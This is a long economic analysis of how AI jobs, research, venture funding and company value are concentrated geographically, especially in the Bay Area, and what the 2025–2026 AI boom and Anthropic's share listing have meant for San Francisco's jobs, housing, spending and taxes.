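Silicon Valley survived a shock that might have sent it into a decline like Detroit's. It lost more than 140,000 high-tech jobs between 2000 and 2004, according to official figures cited in *Every tech IPO cycle promised to spread wealth around* (Lopopolo, 2026). By 2008, its remaining high-tech workers earned 61% more than their peers elsewhere, and six of its 11 high-tech industries were more concentrated there than in 2001.

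A few metros then pulled further ahead. Atkinson and colleagues studied 13 industries with very high research spending and many technical workers, including software, aircraft, medicines and computer chips. These industries accounted for 3% of American jobs and two-thirds of business research spending. Between 2005 and 2017, more than 90% of the industries' job growth occurred in five metros (Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego), whose combined share of the industries' jobs rose from 17.6% to 22.8%.

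The 90% figure can mislead because the national total was small. Together with the change in shares, it implies that employment in the 13 industries grew by only about 8% nationally in twelve years, rising about 40% in the five metros and about 1% in the rest of the country. The share of such jobs held by the 20 largest hubs together increased much less, from 59% of the total for all metros in 2001 to nearly 61% in 2017.

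Studies that define the technology sector differently also show it becoming more geographically concentrated. Brookings' *Tech is still concentrating* found this in four digital service industries. Brookings' *Superstars, rising stars, and the rest*, which covers six industries, reports that eight established hubs increased their share of jobs from 36.8% in 2015 to 38.2% in 2019.

The pandemic interrupted the trend. Job growth in the eight hubs slowed from 4.9% in 2019 to 2.9% in 2020, though their combined share still rose slightly. Brookings' *Tech jobs are finally spreading out* reports that between 2020 and 2022 San Francisco and San Jose lost share in digital services for the first time in decades, while Dallas, Denver, Miami and Salt Lake City gained. By 2026 New York had more technology workers than San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San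 Francisco*.

Remote work could also even out pay across cities, since an employer hiring people who can work from anywhere has to match wages elsewhere. Agrawal and Brueckner, in *Work-from-Home and Wage Convergence Across Cities*, found some evidence of this in occupations that people can do from home, but their results were mixed.

Brookings found that even as digital jobs in general spread out, a quarter of job postings for generative AI were in the Bay Area and 60% were in 20 metros. Software had become an older industry with routine work that could move, while a few teams were still working out how to build generative AI.

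### How 1,286 technologies spread

The most systematic evidence on this life cycle comes from *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*), which traces 1,286 technologies through patents and job advertisements.

They began with the full text of about three million American patents filed between 1976 and 2014. From these they took two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that were not in ordinary use before 1970 and that appeared in heavily cited patents. They looked up each phrase in Wikipedia and kept those whose articles describe a technology rather than a problem or a management idea. A technology "emerges" in the year it reaches a threshold number of citation-weighted patents, provided it then grows by at least 10% a year for five years. By this measure, the mobile phone emerged in 1985 and machine learning, the family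 of methods behind today's AI, in 1994.

A technology's pioneer locations are the metros where most of its early patenting took place. Kalyani and colleagues ranked urban areas by their patents in each technology in the ten years after it emerged, then went down the list until they had at least half of the total. The pioneer locations for machine learning are New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco.

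To judge which technologies mattered economically, the researchers counted mentions in the conference calls where listed companies discuss their results with investors. The 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions also had the most concentrated origins. Silicon Valley (San Francisco and San Jose) supplied 29% of their pioneer locations, and the Northeast Corridor (Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington) supplied 28%. Five metros produced 42% of the patents that mention these technologies, while the five largest labour markets held 19% of the workforce.

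Next, they searched job postings from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mention at least one of the technologies. For each technology, they scored 917 urban areas by dividing each area's share of the postings that mention the technology by its share of all postings. They measured concentration as the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean. This measure is 0 when every area has its proportionate share. It was 4.69 for the average technology, compared with 2.90 for the distribution of college graduates.

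Concentration fell by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerged. If it kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero after 54 years. Comparing older technologies with younger ones, instead of following each technology over time, gives 82 years for the most impactful group. Both figures are projections, since the postings cover ten years and the data include few technologies more than 30 years old. Full dispersion is also a very strict standard, because it would require every small town to have its proportionate share, and even college graduates are not spread that evenly.

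How fast jobs spread depends on what the worker does with the technology. Kalyani and colleagues separated job postings that involve researching, developing or producing a technology, such as designing graphics for virtual-reality training, from those that involve only using it, such as selling cinema tickets from a tablet. They also compared occupations in which more than 60% of workers are graduates with those in which fewer than 30% are.

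| Type of job | Fall in concentration per year | Time for concentration to halve at that rate | Pioneer locations' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 3.8% | 18 years | Gone after about 31 years |
| High-skill | 2.7% | 26 years | Gone after about 45 years |
| Using the technology | 3.6% | 19 years | Shrinks steadily |
| Research, development and production | 1.4% | 50 years | No measurable decline |

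Smartphones are an example. People all over the country sell, repair and work with them, but highly educated engineers still develop them mainly in Silicon Valley. Places near a pioneer location share a little of its advantage. When a technology emerges, pioneer locations have more than twice as many of its job postings as their size would suggest, while areas within 100 miles of one have about 16% more than their size would suggest.

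The split between developing and using is less precise than it looks in the table. The researchers sorted postings with a list of keywords. When they checked 1,000 by hand, they found that the keywords correctly identified only 63% of the development jobs and 68% of the jobs that involve use. Random errors of this kind make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference in speed may be larger.

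They name three limits of their study. Employers may never fill the positions they post. The data include the jobs a technology creates but not those it destroys. And once a technology is everywhere, employers stop mentioning it in postings, as they have with electricity. This could make a mature technology look more concentrated than it is.

A region can also lead in research and still lose jobs. Michigan produced half of the early patents on electronic stability control, which stops cars from skidding, long after Detroit had begun to shrink. Rochester was one of four pioneer locations for digital imaging, the technology that ruined Kodak. Engineers in both places kept inventing, but the local industries that had employed far more people declined.

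### How closely AI resembles them

The comparison between AI and earlier technologies is strong for where technology is developed. Kalyani and colleagues' sample includes machine learning itself, and the technologies with the most impact on business had the most concentrated origins. Yet AI also shows that a pioneer location can renew its lead. By their dating, machine learning was 32 years old in 2026, close to the age at which the average pioneer's lead disappears, but generative AI created a new set of development jobs in some of the same metros. A place that keeps its researchers is in a good position to develop the next version of a technology, even after the last one has spread.

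AI also has no equivalent of the factory work that did most to spread income from cars. A car company needed tens of thousands of workers to build its product, and once the work became routine, it could move production to cheaper regions. An AI developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, and the data centres that run the copies employ few people for their cost. Poorer regions can therefore gain from using AI or hosting data centres, but they cannot expect AI developers to bring as many jobs as a car plant did.

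The internet is a closer guide to the gains from using AI, though its advanced and basic uses suggest different outcomes. Reorganising a company's purchasing or customer service around AI resembles advanced internet use, which needed skilled staff and produced gains in places that had them. An ordinary chatbot subscription is more like email, which almost any firm could adopt. A chatbot can also supply some of the skill that advanced internet systems required. If novices gain most from it, as in the customer-support study that Goff cites, places with few experts could benefit more from AI than they did from the internet in the 1990s.

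The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest where AI replaces people. Computers raised demand for graduates in the cities where they lived, but AI might reduce it. A method based on job postings would count the new AI jobs in those cities but miss the accountants and lawyers whom employers no longer hired.

The use of AI may be spreading between regions about ten times faster than earlier technologies did. If so, jobs that use it would take far less than 50 years to spread. But fast adoption does not by itself raise local incomes. Email and web browsing went from rare to nearly universal in large American workplaces within five years, yet Forman and colleagues found no link between them and local wage growth, perhaps because a tool that businesses everywhere use gives no county an advantage.

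## Where AI companies, researchers and investment are

Kalyani and colleagues studied job postings up to 2019, before generative AI became a large business. More recent figures for the Bay Area's share range from 13% of American job postings that involve AI to 91% of the worldwide value of private generative AI companies, mostly because they count different things.

### Job postings and the Brookings maps

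For its 2025 map, Brookings, a Washington research institute, scored metros on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (the use of AI by businesses and workers). It then sorted the metros into six tiers using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups places with similar scores.

| Tier | Metros | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Far ahead in all three groups |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong in all three |
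| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong in two |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong in one |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate in all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind in several |

Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* puts the Bay Area's two metros, San Francisco and San Jose, in its top tier, "Superstars", and 28 others, including New York, Washington, Chicago and Austin, in its second, "Star Hubs". Together the two tiers had about two-thirds of AI-related job postings. The Bay Area had the largest share of any one centre, at 13%, and the Star Hubs combined had roughly half of all postings.

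It is hard to tell whether AI activity has spread since Brookings first mapped it in 2021. *The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu, 2021) compared 384 metros on seven measures: federal research grants, federal contracts, papers at two leading AI conferences, patents, companies, job postings and workers' online profiles. Across all seven, 15 metros held about two-thirds of the activity. In the 2025 map, 30 metros held two-thirds, but that figure covers only job postings, which were already more spread out than papers or patents.

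Comparing job postings alone gives the opposite answer, that AI postings became more concentrated. In 2019 the 36 leading metros had nearly 60% of AI postings (the next 87 had 36%, and the other 261 had about 5%). The 30 leading metros in the later map had 67%. This comparison is no more reliable, because Muro and Liu grouped metros by activity per resident. Their leading 36 included university towns such as Ames, Iowa, but left out Chicago and Dallas, which are now Star Hubs.

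Brookings reports "only modest diffusion" beyond the main centres. Muro sounded more hopeful in Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025), where he spoke of "quite legitimate diffusion of the elements of success". Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce's *Metro Metrics August 2026* (2026) still cited the 2025 map to show Madison, Wisconsin, in the top 10% of metros. The map's job data, including the 22,043 postings reported in Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*, date from 2024.

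Job postings are also a loose measure of who builds AI. Muro and Liu counted a posting if it mentioned at least one AI skill, so their largest AI employers included JPMorgan Chase in New York and American Express in Lincoln, Nebraska. Such companies mostly apply AI to their own business. The total also depends heavily on the data supplier. One found 163,000 AI postings in the United States in 2019, while another's figures imply about 428,000. A posting for a researcher who will earn $1 million also counts the same as one for a junior analyst.

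### Where researchers work

Leading AI research is more concentrated than AI hiring. The Bay Area produced about a quarter of American papers at the two conferences in 2019 and 2020. The 87 metros in Muro and Liu's middle tier had 36% of AI job postings and 37% of federal research grants for AI, but only 15% of the papers.

In their paper count, Muro and Liu assigned a company's papers to its headquarters, so work by a Google researcher in New York counted towards the Bay Area. The count also leaves out research that AI developers keep secret, which may include their most valuable work.

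Researchers often leave the places that train them. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States*, an older study from a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped where the top university programmes, AI specialists and investment were, and the three maps did not fully match. A university town can therefore pay to educate researchers who later earn salaries and pay taxes in another region. PitchBook (2026), a company that tracks private investment, describes the people who can build the most capable models as scarce and clustered on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area, though this is its analysts' judgement rather than a head count.

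The leading developers also hire elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in New York, Seattle, London, Dublin, Zurich and Tokyo. Some of these offices mainly handle sales and local regulation, but those in London and Zurich also employ researchers. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, was founded in London in 2010 and has its headquarters there.

A new office can depend on very few people. In late 2024 OpenAI chose Zurich for an office after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's staff there, and about six months later Meta hired all three. Offices like these bring some very high salaries to other cities, but most statistics on investment and company value assign the whole firm to the city of its headquarters.

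### Where the investment goes

Venture capital is much more concentrated than research. The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026), citing Crunchbase data, reports that AI companies worldwide raised $211 billion in 2025, and that Bay Area companies received 60% of it through 22% of the deals. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the US total at $166 billion, so the Bay Area received about 76% of the national amount. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the Bay Area receives more than 70% of North American AI funding.

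PitchBook reports that American start-ups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and that 86% of it went to AI companies. PitchBook defines AI companies broadly and includes the payments company Stripe. Its regional figures cover start-ups in all industries. The shares and averages below are calculated from its second-quarter totals.

| Region, second quarter of 2026 | Share of dollars | Share of deals | Average deal |
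|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 69% | 21% | $130 million |
| New York | 8% | 14% | $22 million |
| Los Angeles | 6% | 6% | $39 million |
| Boston | 4% | 6% | $25 million |
| Seattle | 1% | 2% | $18 million |
| Rest of the country | 13% | 51% | $10 million |

Much of the Bay Area's lead in dollars comes from one company, Anthropic, which raised $65 billion that quarter, including $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. Without that round, the Bay Area's share falls from 69% to 43%. Dowd (2026), in *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025*, found a similar share, 41.3%, of the money raised in 2025 by start-ups that use Carta, a service for managing share ownership. Those companies raised about $97 billion in total, less than a third of PitchBook's figure for the year, so the sample evidently lacks most of the giant rounds. The Bay Area thus receives about 40% of venture capital outside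 the few largest rounds, which raise its overall share to about 70%.

PitchBook counts $492 billion invested in Bay Area companies between the start of 2025 and June 2026, about 67% of the national total. According to J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update H1 2026* (2026), San Francisco companies raised ten times as much as New York companies in the twelve months to June 2026, in one and a half times as many deals. The average San Francisco deal was therefore much larger.

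The Bay Area's share of new companies has also been rising, though from a much lower level. Its share of American seed rounds, in which start-ups raise their first substantial outside money, rose by five percentage points in 2025 to about a third, according to Crunchbase figures republished by CryptoRank. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) puts the region's share of all deals in the first three quarters of 2025 at 22%, its second-highest in a decade. Start-ups still form all over the country, but these figures don't show the AI boom dispersing them.

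Investors may be spreading out a little. The Bay Area attracted half of all the money committed to American venture funds over the past decade. But Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, reports that in 2026 New York overtook the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years in the number of funds closed by emerging managers, meaning investors who are still building a record. A New York fund can still invest in San Francisco companies, so this affects where investors earn fees and profits more than where developers hire.

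Venture funding in smaller regions swings too much for one quarter to show a trend. GeekWire's *Venture funding drops in Seattle region as AI boom reshapes startup world* (2026) reports that funding in the Seattle area fell by about 40% in the first half of 2026, to $2.7 billion. Bishop's *Rocket fuel* (2026) reports that the area raised a record $3.5 billion in the third quarter alone, while national funding fell by 40%. Two of the three rounds behind the record went to Stoke Space, which builds rockets, and Helion, which works on fusion power.

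Venture statistics leave out the AI spending of large listed companies. Google and Meta in the Bay Area, and Microsoft and Amazon in the Seattle area, pay for much of their AI work from their own profits. Seattle therefore matters far more to AI development than its 1% share of venture funding suggests.

### What private AI companies are worth

The highest figure for the Bay Area comes from Jain, who found that it had 91% of the combined value of 97 companies at the end of 2025. No other city had more than 2%. The analysis appeared on the blog of Elad Gil, who invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in how people see the industry. The valuations come from the data company CB Insights.

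Generative AI companies made up 22% of the $5.8 trillion value of all private companies worth over a billion dollars, or about $1.3 trillion. Two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about two-thirds of that. OpenAI was worth $500 billion, and Anthropic gained $334 billion in value in 2025 alone. The Bay Area's share of the remainder is roughly three-quarters.

Ten of the 15 leading private American companies on PitchBook's June 2026 list are in the Bay Area, and they have 94% of the list's combined estimated value. Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, the Bay Area's share is 80%. Some companies on the list have little connection to AI.

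Jain's result depends on his definition of a generative AI company, which excludes companies both inside and outside the Bay Area. He leaves out Databricks, a San Francisco data company valued at $134 billion in its last funding round, and Anduril, a defence company in southern California, because generative AI does not bring in most of their revenue. He also leaves out listed companies, including Nvidia, Google and Meta in the Bay Area and Microsoft and Amazon in the Seattle area. If he included listed companies, Seattle's share would no longer be below 2%.

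Old valuations are another weakness in the data. About 60% of the companies that were worth a billion dollars in December 2021 have kept that status without raising money since, and some would probably be worth less today. Such companies are more common in New York, Europe and India than in the Bay Area, so data covering all industries understate the Bay Area's lead.

The value attributed to a region can also change without anyone moving. In early 2026 the rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, an AI developer headquartered in Palo Alto, in a deal worth $250 billion. SpaceX has its legal headquarters in Texas, but Jain lists it under Los Angeles. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November will have a similar effect, because a count of private companies at the end of 2026 will no longer include it. This will lower the Bay Area's measured share even though Anthropic has not left San Francisco.

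### Why the share rises from postings to company value

The Bay Area's share grows as the measure moves from ordinary hiring towards expected profits.

| Measure | Bay Area share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| AI job postings, 2024 | 13% | United States |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, 2019–2020 | About 25% | United States |
| Venture funding for AI, 2025 | About 76% | United States |
| Value of private generative AI companies, end of 2025 | 91% | World |

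AI job postings are the most dispersed because they include jobs at businesses that use AI, and these exist everywhere. A hospital group in Nashville or a bank in Charlotte needs some staff with AI skills, but not a team that can train a new model. Few employers need such a team, and most of the reasons for firms to cluster apply especially strongly to those that do, so research staff are more concentrated than AI staff in general.

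Funding is even more concentrated than employment because companies differ much more in how much money they raise than in how many people they employ. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars for computing even if its staff fits in a few office buildings. One such company can raise more in a quarter than thousands of start-ups elsewhere combined.

PitchBook's figures show investment becoming more concentrated as companies grow. Four hubs (the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston) received 60% of the dollars invested at the earliest stage and 97% at the last stage. Their share of deals rose much less, from 43% to 57%, so companies outside the hubs reach the last stage but raise far less money there.

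A company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn over many years. If they expect a few developers to take most of the profits, those few become worth far more than their rivals, even rivals with similar numbers of staff. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising its first large round (Series A) was worth about twice as much as a comparable company outside AI. Among companies raising a fourth large round or later, the median AI company was worth nearly seven times as much.

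Valuations can also change much faster than payrolls. The valuation at which Anthropic raised money rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months. PitchBook warns that such figures can mislead because they apply the highest price in a round to the whole company, even though some investors paid less. Job postings and research staff are a better guide to which regions receive wages from AI developers now, since valuations reflect expected profits that may never arrive.

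### The same pattern in other countries

No foreign city attracts nearly as much investment as the Bay Area. Bay Area start-ups of all kinds raised $154 billion in 2025, while the next ten start-up centres raised $118 billion together, according to data from the research company Dealroom in *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (Walker, 2026). In Jain's count, London, Paris and Beijing each had less than 2% of the total value of generative AI companies, or about $25 billion. This limit shows little about concentration inside other countries, because London could have nearly all of Britain's total and still fall below it.

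Britain's AI companies and laboratories are mostly in London. Cambridge and Oxford have leading universities and some companies of their own, but both are about an hour from London by train, and successful firms often move to the capital. Wayve, which develops software for self-driving cars, began in Cambridge in 2017 and now has its headquarters in London. London receives the salaries of Google DeepMind's British staff, but because Google bought the company in 2014, the profits go to the shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

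AI development in France is centred on Paris. Meta opened a research laboratory there in 2015, and Google followed with its own. In 2023 three former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral AI there, now the best-known French developer. Foreign-owned laboratories can therefore train the founders of local companies, though in this case the benefit went to Paris, which was already the country's richest region.

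Canada's two main AI centres are Toronto and Montreal, and the country's experience shows how a region can lose the gains from its own research. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built an image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI. Google bought their small company the next year, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Toronto now has Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, and Montreal has Mila, a large academic institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. Both cities remain important for research, but neither has a company on the scale of OpenAI.

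Bengaluru is India's main AI centre. Google and Microsoft have research laboratories there, Anthropic chose it for its first Indian office, and the local developer Sarvam AI builds models for Indian languages. Many of the city's engineers work for foreign companies, so the city receives their wages while much of the profit goes abroad.

China's leading AI developers are spread over more cities than America's. Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot AI are in Beijing, close to the country's top two universities. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, MiniMax is in Shanghai, and Tencent and Huawei are in Shenzhen. Hangzhou and Shanghai are about an hour apart by fast train and can be counted as one region, so these companies are in three regions, while nearly all of the most prominent American start-ups are in one.

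Counts of company value badly understate these cities' shares. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was worth $300 billion at the end of 2025, far above the 2% limit, so it cannot be among Jain's 97 companies even though it is one of China's main AI developers. Jain's count also excludes listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had raised no outside money when its models became famous in January 2025, so it had no market valuation. A fuller count would give Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen much larger shares. It would not show AI development bringing income to China's poorer inland provinces, because all four cities are already among the richest in the country.

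## What the AI boom has done for San Francisco

The Economist's *San Francisco, AI capital of the world, is an economic laggard* (2026) describes the local economy as struggling, even though any local benefit from hosting AI developers should be easiest to see there. It puts the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion, and that of 91 other private AI companies in the city at $600 billion. Some of the gains may have gone to neighbouring counties, since the city has about 826,000 residents, less than a fifth of its metro's population. But city records show that this boom differs from earlier ones.

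### Three technology booms compared

In August 2026, Ted Egan, San Francisco's chief economist, compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and the boom that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, in 2025 dollars | About $130 billion | About $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in occupied office space in San Francisco, square feet | No figure | +5.3 million | −7.5 million |
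| Change in the city's technology jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all jobs in the city | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Investors put in six times as much as in 2011–13, and the city lost jobs.

The size of the technology losses is uncertain. At a panel in April, covered by Mission Local (2026), Egan said that the city had lost more than 30,000 technology jobs in three years, nearly all of the jobs it lost. In his August figures, technology accounts for only 38% of the total. The share matters because a slump confined to technology would point to changes within that industry, while a broader one would point to the city's slow recovery from the pandemic.

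The pandemic certainly contributed to the job losses. San Francisco's office workers stayed at home more than those in most large American cities, and many companies gave up space when their leases expired. The AI boom therefore began in a shrinking local economy, and the city might have lost even more jobs without it. But Egan thinks AI probably also contributed to the losses, because older technology companies cut staff as they adopted it. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are other plausible causes, and his figures don't separate the causes.

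### Why so little of the money stayed

AI developers in San Francisco spend much of the money they raise elsewhere, because computing is their largest cost and most of the chips and data centres are outside the region. They also keep some venture money in the bank for a year or two, and some is used to buy shares from earlier owners, so a record funding round does not mean record spending in the same year.

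The companies also employ few people for their size. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled up to a full year) reached $47 billion in May 2026, or almost $9 million for each of the 5,300 staff it had by September. Salesforce, the business-software company that was San Francisco's largest technology employer in the previous boom, had about 76,000 staff worldwide and $38 billion in revenue in its financial year to January 2025, or $500,000 per employee. Anthropic therefore has about one-eighteenth as many staff per dollar of sales.

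Older companies, meanwhile, moved payroll out of the city. According to business tax filings that Egan cited in April, technology companies based in San Francisco paid 44% of their wages in the city in 2021 and only 11% in 2024. His August slides link this trend to companies that existed before the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about the new AI developers. But it shows how much judging by headquarters location can overstate local employment.

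In April, Egan also asked why apartments were in such demand when employers were hiring so little. One explanation he suggested is that technology workers were moving back whether or not they had jobs in the city. Job statistics count workers by their employer's location, so a programmer who lives in San Francisco and works remotely for a company in Austin helps push up rents but isn't included in the city's job count.

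### The recovery of 2026

San Francisco's economy improved during 2026. In May, the San Francisco Controller's Office suggested in its *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) that the economy might have reached a turning point. Unemployment had fallen to 3.7% by June, and by August the office said growth was accelerating, mainly because of AI investment.

AI's contribution is most directly visible in the city's office market. OpenAI and Anthropic each leased about 1 million square feet within two years, making them the city's second- and fourth-largest office tenants (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded*). AI companies occupy a total of 6 million square feet in the city, according to the Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2026). The office vacancy rate fell by 3.7 percentage points in a year, though it still exceeded 30%.

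AI's effect on jobs is less clear. Technology employment grew only modestly in the year to June 2026, and most of the new jobs were in health care and tourism. The AI industry may support some of the tourism jobs by attracting business visitors, but the Bay Area also hosted the Super Bowl in February and World Cup matches in the summer. PNC's *Regional Economics Analysis San Francisco February 2026* (2026) estimated that the Super Bowl alone could create nearly 3,500 jobs. Hospitals would probably have hired even without the AI boom, since an ageing population needs more care.

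PNC also reports that wages in San Francisco fell by 3.2% in 2025. Even in a city where a few researchers earn millions, average pay can fall when well-paid technology jobs disappear and restaurants and hospitals do most of the hiring.

California as a whole shows a similar split between output and employment. Jennewein (2026), in *UCLA*, reports that the UCLA Anderson Forecast described the state in September as combining "superior economic growth and inferior employment performance". State unemployment was 5.1% that month, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Vital signs* (2026). California lost 9,300 jobs in September but had gained 129,300 over the year. That 0.72% rise was weak for a boom but more than twice the national rate of 0.31%.

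Rents and home prices have responded much more strongly than employment. Asking rents for vacant apartments in the city rose by 14% between March and July, and by September *San Francisco unveils tenant protection plan as city rents spike over 25%* (Kafton, 2026) reported an increase of more than a quarter. Prices of single-family homes rose by 17% in a year, according to figures from the estate agency Compass cited by Hong, while home prices fell across the state. This is what the housing model predicts for a city that builds little. By June, higher rents had not led to a sustained increase in building permits.

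### Who owns the new wealth, and when they can sell it

Anthropic's November listing showed how much wealth a small workforce can hold. The investment firm Hill estimated that the average employee, excluding the seven founders, was worth more than $44 million at the offer price of $83 a share (cited in Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). Some 598 employees, about one in nine, had at least $100 million. These large fortunes raise the average, so a recent recruit may own far less.

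At $44 million each, the 5,300 staff would hold about $233 billion. The founders had roughly $20 billion each, or $140 billion in total, and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, staff and founders together held about $433 billion. Within days the price slipped to about $88, which cut that total by tens of billions.

Most of this wealth existed before the listing. Private investors already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June (Bowers 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*). The listing mattered mainly because it let employees turn shares into cash. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing owners may not sell, to prevent everyone from selling at once.

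Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the 10% allowance for staff at the start also covered former staff, consultants, and directors other than the founders. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the group's total at 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Further batches, which also include other owners' shares, become available on these dates:

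| Date | Shares that owners may sell |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

Even after the last of these dates, only about a fifth of the locked-up shares will be available to sell. The rest will become available in stages over the next year. Owners may keep their shares, and if many sell, the price could fall before others are allowed to sell.

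OpenAI may produce a second wave. It filed confidential papers for its own listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion.

Redfin, a property company, compared this wealth with the value of local homes. In August, Hong reports, it estimated that OpenAI's current and former staff would have $135 billion after tax if the company reached its expected valuation, and that Anthropic's would have $63 billion. Together, that would equal nearly a third of the value of all homes in the San Francisco metro area. Redfin's figure for Anthropic now looks low. If half of the $233 billion went in tax, Anthropic's staff would still have about $117 billion, which would raise the combined total to roughly two-fifths of the homes' value.

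No one expects them to do so, since many live elsewhere and most will keep some shares or invest in other things. But house prices depend on the few homes for sale at any time, so a much smaller sum can move them. Redfin's comparison implies that the housing stock is worth a little over $600 billion. If 4% of it changes hands each year, buyers spend about $25 billion. Anthropic's first $26 billion of sellable staff shares would leave about $13 billion if tax took half, which could cover about half of that spending without mortgages.

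Some of this wealth will probably go into housing. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that many employees plan to buy and furnish family homes, support relatives and give to charity.

### From share wealth to local jobs

Buying an existing house moves money from the buyer to the seller and creates little work. Jobs in restaurants, shops and building firms depend on how much of their wealth people spend on other things. The best-known estimate of this spending is in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek.

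The economists compared jobs and pay across American counties whose residents own very different amounts of shares. When the national stock market rises, residents of counties with more share wealth gain more, for reasons unrelated to local business. Jobs and pay also rose more in these counties, especially in industries that serve local customers. Employment did not rise in industries that sell mainly to other places, which suggests that local spending caused the increase. The results imply that people spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

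At that rate, an employee with $44 million would spend an extra $1.3 million a year. For the whole workforce, suppose that Bay Area residents own three-quarters of the $233 billion, or $175 billion. They would spend about $5.2 billion more a year. If 60% of that pays for local goods and services, local businesses receive $3.1 billion, and if $150,000 in sales supports one job, the spending supports about 21,000 jobs. (The three-quarters, the 60% and the $150,000 are invented.)

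The true number is probably lower. The $233 billion is before tax, and someone with $100 million may spend less of each dollar than ordinary shareholders do. Egan told Bowers, "You can only have so many cars." At 1 cent per dollar instead of 3, the same calculation gives 7,000 jobs. The owners may also have started spending some of the money while Anthropic was still private.

Economists often measure these wider effects with a local multiplier, the number of other local jobs each new job supports through spending and supply chains. In *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), Enrico Moretti estimated that each new high-technology job in a metro supports five others, such as waiters, teachers and lawyers. Later estimates are much lower. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre, concluded in 2019 that a typical new job supports 0.3 to 0.7 others.

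If all 5,300 of Anthropic's staff worked in the Bay Area, Moretti's multiplier of five would imply 26,500 additional jobs, while the later range would imply 1,600 to 3,700. San Francisco's recent losses fit the lower estimates better. With a multiplier of five, the loss of 17,900 technology jobs should eventually have eliminated almost 90,000 other jobs in the city, but it lost 29,000 others between 2023 and 2025. This comparison is rough, because tourism was recovering at the time and some laid-off workers stayed in the city and lived on savings.

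Neither multiplier was designed for employees who hold an average of $44 million in shares. The 7,000 to 21,000 jobs in the spending example amount to between 1.3 and 4 further jobs for each Anthropic employee. AI developers may therefore support unusually many local jobs per employee, but few per dollar of company value. Scarce housing limits this effect, because restaurants struggle to hire more cooks if cooks cannot afford to live nearby. Part of the extra spending then raises prices and wages instead of employment.

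### What the city and the state collect

San Francisco's government receives little of the new wealth. California law bars cities from taxing income, Bowers explains, and a 2019 proposal for a local tax on stock-market listings was never adopted. The city does tax businesses, but the amount owed depends partly on how much of a company's payroll is in the city, so an AI developer with few local staff pays less than its revenue would suggest. Rising home values bring in money slowly, because California limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2% a year until someone sells it.

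In April the city faced a two-year deficit of $643 million. Mayor Daniel Lurie planned to cut spending by $400 million, including $100 million from eliminating positions and laying off staff. A city government can be short of money even while some of the world's most valuable private companies operate there.

The state stands to collect much more. California taxes profits on shares at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3%. If employees had sold all of the first $26 billion of shares and owed the top rate on the full amount, the state would have collected about $3.5 billion, or 1% to 2% of its annual general budget. The actual amount will be smaller, because some staff live in other states and those who donate shares can avoid the tax on their gains.

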